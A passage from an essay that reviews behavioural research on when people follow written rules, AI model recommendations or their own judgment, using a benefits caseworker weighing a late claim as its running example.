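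Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, measured trust with money as well as ratings. In a trust game, a participant decides how much of a small sum to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Before playing, participants learned how their partner had judged a moral dilemma. When the dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, participants sent 59% of their money to partners who would not push him and 40% to partners who would.

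The preference reversed in a dilemma about a wounded soldier. He is caught in a trap, the enemy will torture him to death, and he begs his commander not to leave him behind. Participants sent 64% of their money to a partner who thought the commander should kill him, and 51% to one who thought killing was always wrong. They also expected the first partner to return more. However, they did not rate the first partner as significantly more trustworthy, and they rated that partner as less moral.

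The soldier's wishes were slightly ambiguous, so Everett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 454 people and had him explicitly ask either to be killed or not to be killed. Participants rated partners who respected his request as more moral and more trustworthy, and sent them more money. The partner's stated reason made no significant difference as long as the judgment matched what the soldier wanted. When the judgment went against his wishes, participants thought worse of a partner who would kill him against his will than of one who would refuse to kill him when he asked.

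In a release carried by Newswise, Pizarro said that we like people who keep to moral rules because those rules protect other people's wishes, not because they follow rules to the letter. This explanation helps reconcile these results with the later ones. The advisor who responded to the numbers broke a rule against the interests of the person it protected, while the soldier's commander would break it at that person's request. A caseworker who grants a late claim resembles the commander more closely, because the claimant asked her to. But waiving a deadline also affects other people, such as taxpayers and claimants whom the office refused last month for being two days late, whereas the soldier's dilemma involves no such third parties.

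### A robot with programmers

People may also judge a machine's decision differently when they think about who designed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save the four but kill a fifth miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Agent | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
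|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Repair robot that company engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers cut the share of participants who thought the robot's action was permissible by about 9 percentage points (p = .029), and the share who thought the robot should do it by about 10 (p = .008). The shift towards stricter moral rules was modest, since most people still approved and some comparisons with the repairman were not statistically significant. A language model also classified more of the participants' written explanations as rule-based when the agent was the engineers (26.7%) than when it was the robot alone (17.3%).

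Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to giving a machine such a decision at all, or they may feel that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. The second would matter in the benefits office. A caseworker who pays one late claim makes a single exception, but a model that recommends payment in every similar case in effect changes the deadline without anyone's authorization.

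The experiment did not specify whether the engineers had written explicit instructions or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie suggest, but did not test, that explicit instructions may seem more deliberate and so be judged more strictly. If so, the office's model might draw less criticism than a written instruction to ignore the deadline would.

### What a rule says and what it is for

Siding with the rule is simple only if people agree on what the rule requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. His critic Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would exclude a military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, so the text seems to cover it, but on a pedestal it would threaten neither the quiet nor the safety that the rule presumably protects.

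In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested how ordinary people judge whether someone has broken a rule. In their scenarios, an act could violate the rule's text without violating its purpose, or the reverse. Both text and purpose influenced people's judgments, but the text had more influence. People gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose when conditions encouraged analysis rather than spontaneous judgment.

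Hannikainen and colleagues extended this work in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). In a survey experiment in 15 countries, people generally relied more on the letter of a rule than on its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied by country. Legal experts relied on the letter even more than lay people did, because they were better able to set aside their moral opinion of the act. Officials who apply rules all day may resemble the experts, although benefits officers don't have a lawyer's training.

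The 2022 paper also tested a possible reason for this tendency. Two players had to interpret a rule without communicating, and earned a reward if their answers matched. The reward made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. People who may disagree about the purpose of a deadline can still count the days, so the literal reading is the easiest one for them to agree on. This is good evidence that rules make decisions predictable, and it gives an office with many caseworkers a reason to follow the text even if each of them would rather consider the purpose.

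Overseers may still not enforce the text. These experiments mostly asked whether someone had broken a rule, but a caseworker can agree that a claim is late and still believe she should pay it. If the claimant was in hospital, the caseworker may also reason that the deadline exists to discourage careless delay and that refusing him would not serve that purpose. She could then present the model's recommendation as a way of respecting the rule.

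### What mock jurors punish

Studies of medical liability come closer to the caseworker's problem, because in some of their cases an AI recommends departing from established practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so higher ratings imply less risk of liability.

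Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

| Doctor's decision | US lay people, 2021 (1,356) | US lay people, 2026 (1,202) | German lay people (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
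|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The two middle rows cover the cases where the AI and standard care conflicted. In the 2021 experiment, the doctor who followed the AI (second row) was rated slightly but significantly higher than the doctor who followed standard care (third row; d = 0.31). If standard care gave doctors the best protection, the third row should have the higher ratings. In the 2026 paper, ratings of the two decisions did not differ significantly in any of the three groups, though German lay people leaned slightly towards standard care.

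Tacconelli and colleagues describe the two decisions as statistically equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences of at least half a standard deviation. The 2021 advantage for the AI passed the same kind of test. A smaller preference for either the AI or standard care could therefore still exist and might matter in a close lawsuit.

These results count against the legal scholars' prediction, but they may understate how strongly a written rule influences overseers. The standard dose was what doctors usually give, and no employer had ordered the doctor to use it. The AI also had regulatory approval and the hospital used it routinely, so a doctor who followed it could point to an authority too. The benefits office's deadline has more authority than the standard dose did, and the contractor's model may have less than the hospital's AI.

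Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who chose a nonstandard dose when the AI had recommended the standard one, although among German lay people the differences between the lowest ratings were too small to be significant. An overseer who fears blame therefore risks the most when she follows her own judgment against both the AI and standard practice.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

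The experiments on radiologists show how blame affects the choice between a model and one's own judgment, not between a model and a written rule. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 people considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that a radiologist could be worse off legally for missing something an AI had found than for missing it with no AI involved.

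AZmed's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that in a case about a missed brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist if the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly after learning the AI's error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding against the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Presumably, disagreeing with a machine looks more reasonable to people who know how often it raises false alarms.

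The same team then tested whether evidence of independent work would give a radiologist more protection. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan once, with the AI's warning already in view, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after seeing the warning. The radiologist's conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, but the second gave more evidence that the radiologist had thought about the case independently.

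Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists now have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement will count against them if they are wrong. Their caution then causes patients unnecessary tests and worry. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to rely too much on a model even if they have no particular trust in it.

### When blame favours the rule and when it favours the model

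Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance that a decision causes harm and the chance that others hold the doctor liable if it does. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk of blame, and the caseworker can do the same. Suppose refusing a late claim under the deadline is wrong 30% of the time, but reviewers blame her for only 10% of the wrong refusals because she followed the rule. Suppose also that granting a claim on the model's advice is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers blame her for 60% of the wrong grants.

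| Decision | Chance it is wrong | Chance of blame if wrong | Overall risk of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the deadline and refuse | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Follow the model and grant | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Follow the deadline and refuse, with the model's advice on file | 30% | 40% | 12% |

With these invented figures, enforcing the deadline is safer for her in the first comparison, although it is wrong three times as often. The last row assumes that the office keeps the model's recommendation and shows it to anyone who hears an appeal. A wrong refusal then looks as if she ignored a warning, as it did for the radiologists, so following the model becomes safer for her.

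Fear of blame should push overseers toward the written rule most strongly when the rule is clear and binding, the model has no official standing, and nobody outside the office sees its output. It should push them toward the model when management has approved it, its advice stays on record, and the harm that follows is the one it predicted. Overseers would find it easier to disagree with the model if its error rate were published and if they recorded their own view before seeing its recommendation.

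The people who review her work also affect her decision. An auditor looking for improper payments will ask why she ignored the deadline, while a tribunal hearing appeals from refused claimants will ask why she ignored the model. If she expects audits more often than appeals, she has reason to refuse the claim even if she believes the model is right.

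## Whether people prefer a rule they can read to a model they cannot

Apart from the question of blame, the caseworker can read the deadline but not the model. This difference should make overseers favour written rules if people distrust what they cannot understand, or models if people assume that a complicated system can do more than a simple one.

Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which is to give people a simple rule and a learned model that disagree about the same case and record which one they follow. The closest studies give people one algorithm's advice at a time and vary how simple or readable the algorithm is. Their results look contradictory unless one distinguishes between liking a rule, following it, and being able to see when it fails, all of which can be meant by "preferring the rule".

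### A simple average and a learned model at a fashion company

The closest thing to a direct test is a field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Employees at Tapestry, the company behind the Coach and Kate Spade brands, decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that half of the decisions came with recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays.

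Employees accepted more of the learned model's recommendations than the average's, even though the two algorithms performed about equally well. To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people, including 10 who made these decisions. When the average produced a surprising number, employees examined the calculation, came up with a story about why the number was wrong, and overruled it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", and it led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Employees could not question the learned model in this way, and they also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

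The colleagues' involvement makes the result hard to interpret, because employees may have trusted the people who built the model more than its complexity. The two algorithms also used different information, and an employee who knew a holiday was coming had a sensible reason to correct an average that ignored it. Most importantly, each decision came with only one recommendation, so employees were choosing between an algorithm and their own judgment. A caseworker who overrules the deadline because the model recommends a grant is in a different position, since she has the model's support.

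### What people say they want

People usually say they want to understand the systems that advise them. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 450 students in an operations management class, and 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. Students in the class also chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. An algorithm recommended adding parts in order of their value relative to their weight, which gave the best possible answer in every round. Students who had received an explanation of this method followed the advice less often than those who had not.

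Like students, members of the public want explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 participants rated how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions. The average rating in representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants thought understanding mattered most for applications such as parole decisions and least for ones such as organising photographs. Understanding was about equally important to them when the AI made the decision and when it only advised a person.

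In two of the studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. The same conditions made people rate explanations as more important when accuracy was not at issue.

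Participants favoured accuracy modestly, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation judging from the published test statistics. This is surprising because an AI at the other end of the slider would be useless. Some participants may have set the slider near the middle to show that they wanted both. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy people would give up for a readable system. Nussberger and colleagues measured only attitudes, so the result doesn't show what people would do with the system's advice.

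People also seem to like simplicity in the answer itself, apart from the method that produced it. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared pairs of solutions to combinatorial problems, where the goal is to find the best combination of items. They tended to prefer the simpler solution, but the measured differences between the solutions explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices.

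Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, tested whether what people like affects what they follow. Their 216 participants judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match, with advice from a trained model. The model used six of the twelve facts that participants could see. About half of the participants chose, for each task, who should pick those six facts:

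- a combination of experts and an algorithm (47.7% of choices);
- experts alone (32.1%);
- an algorithm alone (20.2%).

Everyone else was randomly assigned one of the three methods. The six facts and the advice were actually the same under all three, and only the description differed. Participants saw the model's advice only when it contradicted their first answer, and they switched to it about 45% of the time. Neither the described method nor being allowed to choose it significantly affected how often they switched. The model was right in 62% of these disagreements, so participants would have done better to switch more often.

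The study found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, telling people that experts rather than an algorithm had picked the facts could have made them anywhere from 3 percentage points less likely to 11 points more likely to switch. Expert-chosen inputs are also a weak substitute for an expert-written rule, because a trained model still determined how to combine them. But the study does show that a clear preference about how a system is built need not carry over to following its advice.

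### When a simple method disappoints

Haubitz and colleagues followed up the spare-parts result with a better-controlled experiment. They asked 509 people on Mechanical Turk to forecast demand for ten products from charts of the previous ten periods. Participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts, which were the same for everyone, and could revise their own. One group learned nothing about the algorithm, while another read that it averaged demand over the ten periods. A third group read that it was a neural network, a type of learned model, and read an explanation of how it made its calculations.

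| What people learned about the algorithm | Weight on advice | How well they felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecasts (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 3.65 | 111 |
| It takes an average | 0.36 | 6.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 0.56 | 4.64 | 107 |

People relied least on the method they understood best. The gap in reliance between the average and the neural network was 0.19, larger than the 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found between an algorithm and other people in their first experiment, although the tasks differed.

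Taking the average was the best possible method because demand fluctuated around a constant level. The algorithm's forecasts missed by only 66 units. Participants had no information beyond the ten periods that the algorithm used, so they should have given its advice a weight close to 1 whatever they had read about it. All three groups relied on it too little, and the group that knew it was an average relied on it least.

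Haubitz and colleagues argue that people expect an algorithm to be fairly sophisticated and are disappointed when it is simple. After making their forecasts, participants in the two informed groups rated the algorithm's complexity for the task from 1 (much too simple) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much too complex). Each point below 4 was associated with a drop of about 0.15 in the weight participants put on the advice, while differences in ratings above 4 had no significant effect. After the researchers accounted for these ratings, it no longer mattered which of the two algorithms a participant had read about.

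The ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because someone who had already ignored the advice might have justified this by calling the method too simple. But *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the later journal article, includes a second experiment with a different complex algorithm and more information about the task, and the pattern was the same.

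This kind of disappointment seems more likely with a formula than with a filing deadline, because a deadline doesn't predict anything and nobody expects it to be sophisticated. If the benefits office instead gave its staff a short points score for identifying valid claims, the staff might well dismiss it as too crude, even if it was as accurate as the contractor's model.

### When being able to read the model makes no difference

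Other experiments found that readability had little effect on whether people followed a model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used a learned model that people can read. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals by adding up separate effects:

predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

Six graphs, one for each input, showed the model's entire logic. Among the 180 participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points. The experiment rules out a very large benefit from showing people the graphs, but a smaller, useful benefit remains possible.

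Being allowed to adjust the forecasts mattered more, as it had in the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. When participants could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The caseworker's deadline is easy to read but gives her no such freedom. If she values control more than understanding, she may prefer the model because she can reject its advice.

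*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger tests, with 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Some saw how much each fact added to or took away from the price, while others saw only the prediction. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

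People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were clearly better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely than other people followed the opaque eight-fact model. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The third experiment measured weight on advice and again found no significant difference. In all three of these experiments, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predictions.

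Revealing a simple method reduced its influence in Haubitz and colleagues' study but made no difference here. One possible reason is that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first let participants practise on several apartments and see the true prices, whereas Haubitz and colleagues revealed the actual demand only at the end. People who have some evidence of a model's accuracy have less need to judge it by how sophisticated it sounds. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment offers some support for this, because describing the same predictions as coming from a "human expert" did not change how closely people followed them either. The caseworker seldom learns whether a decision was right, so she may be more like Haubitz and colleagues' participants and judge a method by its apparent sophistication.

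### Whether a readable model is easier to catch out

A readable procedure might still be safer if people could see when it was about to make an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Anyone who could see how the model worked had the information needed to spot the problem.

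| Experiment | Participants | Effect of clarity on following ordinary predictions | Effect of clarity on correcting the strange apartment's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | None found | Corrected it less |
| 2: Typical US prices | 750 | None found | Corrected it less |
| 3: Own estimate first | 1,000 | None found | None found |
| 4: Some people warned | 800 | Not tested | Corrected it less, unless warned |

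In three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its bad prediction than people who could not. The differences were modest, at about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on a rough estimate from the test statistics, but most advocates of readable models would expect the opposite effect.

The most likely explanation is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Writing down their own estimates first may have helped people in the third experiment for a similar reason, since it made them look at each apartment before seeing any model.

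A pilot for the third experiment revealed another risk. After using the clear two-fact model, people began to make first estimates closer to its predictions, before they saw its prediction for the apartment. They had apparently learned its prices for bathrooms and floor area and begun applying them themselves. This helps if the model is good, but it makes their own estimates less useful as a check on it. A caseworker who has applied the same deadline for years may likewise see a late claim as invalid before considering why it was late.

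People may benefit more from knowing what information a model uses than from seeing how it combines that information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own instead of adjusting it for facts only they knew, and this raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even when its workings stayed hidden.

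Suppose the office's model forecasts 100 claims next week, and the manager would have guessed 80. He then learns that a local factory is closing, which will add 30 claims that the model does not take into account. He raises his own guess to 110, averages it with the model's 100 and predicts 105. If the model is right about everything else, he should have added the 30 claims to its forecast and predicted 130. To do that with confidence, he needs to know that factory closures are not among the model's inputs, but not how it calculated 100.

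The same knowledge helps an overseer recognise a broken-leg case. The deadline depends only on a date, so the caseworker can see that it takes no account of a claimant's week in hospital. This helps only if someone reads the rule. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when a scheme for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula written by people.

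With the contractor's model, the caseworker cannot tell whether the recommendation to grant already reflects the hospital stay. If it does, she should not count the stay again as a reason to pay. If the model has no access to medical information, the stay is new evidence that supports its recommendation. A list of the model's inputs would let her tell which is true, even if she could never follow its calculations.

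## Whether people distrust algorithms or favour their own judgment

When the caseworker rejects the model's recommendation, she may distrust the model, or she may trust her own judgment more than any advice. Studies of aversion often cannot separate these two explanations, because participants choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. In studies of appreciation, the comparison is usually between an algorithm and another person. Someone who trusts herself most, an algorithm less and a stranger least will show aversion when the alternative is her own forecast and appreciation when it is a stranger's.

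### People discount advice from everyone

People discount advice from other humans too. They usually move their estimate 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would generally be best. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Logg and colleagues connect it with research on overconfidence, in which people regularly rate their own judgment above their peers'. Another common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the advisor's conclusion.

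Discounting advice does little harm when the advisor is no better than the person receiving it. If the two make equally large and unrelated errors, someone who moves a third of the way towards the advice ends up with a typical error only about 5% larger than someone who moves halfway. Discounting does far more harm when the advice is very good. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards a perfect answer keeps 55% of their original error.

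In the first weight-guessing experiment, participants favoured the algorithm's advice over other people's but moved their own guesses less than halfway towards either. An experimenter who had tested only the algorithm would have seen people discount nearly perfect advice and might have concluded that they distrusted machines.

### An algorithm, a stranger or oneself

In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues tested this explanation by varying who made the human estimate. They used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper and asked 403 people whether a statistical model's estimate or a human's should determine their bonus, which was $1 for an exactly correct rank and less for a near miss. The human estimate was the participant's own for about half of them and another participant's for the rest. No participant had seen the model or the human perform.

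| | Model or oneself (197 people) | Model or another participant (206 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the model | 66% | 88% |
| Average confidence in the model | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Average confidence in the human | 2.86 | 2.53 |

The share of participants who chose the human over the model was 12% when the human was a stranger and 34% when it was the participant. Confidence in the model was almost the same in the two groups, with no significant difference, but participants were significantly more confident in themselves than in a stranger.

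Most people still chose the model over themselves, so favouring one's own judgment does not always produce aversion. In the 2018 airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, however, only 47% chose a model whose forecasts they could not adjust. The timing of the choice may also matter. Participants in Experiment 3 chose before seeing the facts about the state or making an estimate, whereas participants in the weight-guessing experiments had already made an estimate when they received the advice. People may be more attached to a conclusion they have reached than to their general ability to reach one. This is only a possibility, because the tasks and measures also differed, but it could apply to a caseworker who forms a conclusion from the claimant's letter before seeing an algorithm's advice.

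Castelo and colleagues suggest that the results also conflict because Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while aversion researchers studied decisions people made for themselves. That may explain some differences between studies of consumers, but not Experiment 3, in which everyone was trying to earn their own bonus and only the source of the human estimate changed.

Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, proposed that people turn down algorithms because they prefer humans. Both this preference and a dislike of algorithms would lead someone to choose a human over an algorithm. But when no human is available, someone who merely prefers humans should welcome the algorithm's help, while someone who dislikes algorithms may prefer to have no advice.

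Experiment 3 is evidence against a strong, general preference for humans, because only 12% of participants chose the stranger. A preference for oneself fits the results better. But participants expected the stranger to be much less accurate than the model, which could have outweighed a mild preference for humans. The patients studied by Longoni and colleagues preferred a human provider when the providers were otherwise equal, and the human was a professional, not the patient. Morewedge's proposal may therefore describe medical care better than forecasting.

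In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, the alternative to the model was another participant's judgment, and seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose the model. Favouring one's own judgment therefore does not explain all of the paper's results.

### Expertise and a rule anyone could follow

If people reject algorithms partly because they trust their own judgment, they should also reject a good rule when no machine is involved. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) tested what people do with such a rule in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe the experiment in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. They then said which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years, using each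 player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team's position in the standings. The researchers also told them that if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest, they would be right about 75% of the time.

Following the rule every time would have produced about 14 correct answers out of 19. Participants who had done badly on the quiz relied on the rule more and significantly outperformed those who had done well. The more knowledgeable participants were nevertheless more confident in their performance. They had been given the rule in one sentence and told how accurate it was, so neither complexity nor secrecy can explain why they departed from it.

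The experiment compares an explicit rule with intuition more directly than most research on algorithms does. But unlike a caseworker with a deadline, its participants were free to ignore the rule.

Professionals also neglect simple rules when using them is optional. Sieck and Arkes cite a survey in which 96% of US emergency physicians knew of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple aid for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Sieck and Arkes also describe an accurate formula for detecting acute heart disease, which physicians in one emergency room used for 2.8% of patients once it became optional. These figures do not show that overconfidence was the reason, since doctors may also find an aid inconvenient or doubt that it applies to a particular patient.

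In Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people recruited from Mechanical Turk with 70 experts who worked on national security for the US government. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, a Western government or the EU imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. They then received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people.

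The lay people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to the same advice labelled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and less than the 30% that is usual in research on advice. The two groups differed moderately in how much they used advice overall (d = 0.60), but only slightly in how they responded to the two labels (d = 0.23). The professionals seem to have been resisting advice in general more than they were resisting algorithms. Logg and colleagues note a similar result from the law, where experienced attorneys were less likely than law students to use advice when estimating verdicts.

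When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the lay people's. Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' neglect of the advice, but three events are a weak basis for that conclusion. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

Brier score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

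| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain starting to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most of its error came from the question about sanctions, which came on December 29, two days before the deadline. If they had come in January, the advice would have scored 0.03 on that question and 0.18 on average. The experiment is stronger evidence that these professionals discounted advice than that doing so generally made them less accurate.

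### Whether overconfidence is the cause

The baseball experiment and Experiment 4 compared people who already differed in expertise, so the groups may also have differed in ways other than confidence. Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence directly. Their participants used five facts about each prospective juror to judge whether that person would favour physician-assisted suicide, and estimated how likely they were to be right. They could also look at the predictions of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time.

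Participants seldom looked at the equation's answers, did worse than the equation, and were highly overconfident. In the first two experiments, feedback, including the correct answer to each practice case, did not reduce this overconfidence. In the third, stronger feedback comparing people's confidence with their accuracy did reduce it, and people then relied on the equation more and made better judgments. If people had been rejecting the equation only because they disliked being replaced by a formula, correcting their view of their own accuracy should not have made them use it more.

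In three related experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summaries of their own performance. People who could compare their own accuracy with the algorithm's ignored the algorithm on easier tasks and relied on it on harder ones. People can sensibly favour their own judgment if they have a fair idea of how good it is. The caseworker could make this comparison only if the office measured both her accuracy and the model's.

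Teaching people why rules work may also help. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) describe another experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people who learned that a rule was more accurate than human judgment used it more and made better predictions. People offered money for accuracy used the rule less and made worse predictions, even when they knew the rule was better. Neumann and colleagues suggest that people who try harder are more likely to switch strategies or add their own judgment to the rule's answer.

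Arkes and colleagues used simulated data in which nothing outside the rule could improve a prediction. Neumann and colleagues used real data on human performance and showed some participants a short video explaining why a consistent rule beats combining information in one's head. The video increased use of the rule, but it improved accuracy only immediately afterwards, not a month later. Payment for accuracy slightly increased use of the rule this time, so the earlier finding about payment may not apply to every task.

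### Managers who overruled a job test

In laboratory experiments, the people making predictions rarely have information that the algorithm lacks. A manager who has interviewed an applicant does, and could have good reasons to overrule a test score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and responses to work situations. An algorithm based on the performance of earlier workers then rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but did not require them to.

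Hoffman and colleagues measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

To measure overrides, the researchers counted each instance in which a manager hired someone while leaving a better-rated applicant unhired, and divided by the largest number possible:

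exception rate = better-rated applicants passed over, counted for each hire / maximum possible count

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which counts as two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, making six exceptions, the maximum. Her exception rate is 2/6, or 33%, compared with an average of 22% in the study.

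Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the hiring test more often made worse hires. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, workers stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate, or how often the manager overruled the test, was one standard deviation higher. This held even in comparisons between managers at the same location with similar applicants. It suggests that managers didn't overrule the test only when they had better information, since more frequent exceptions should then have led to better hires. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It increased how long workers stayed by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

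The researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent overrides may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. They also compared workers with better-rated applicants whom the same manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise.

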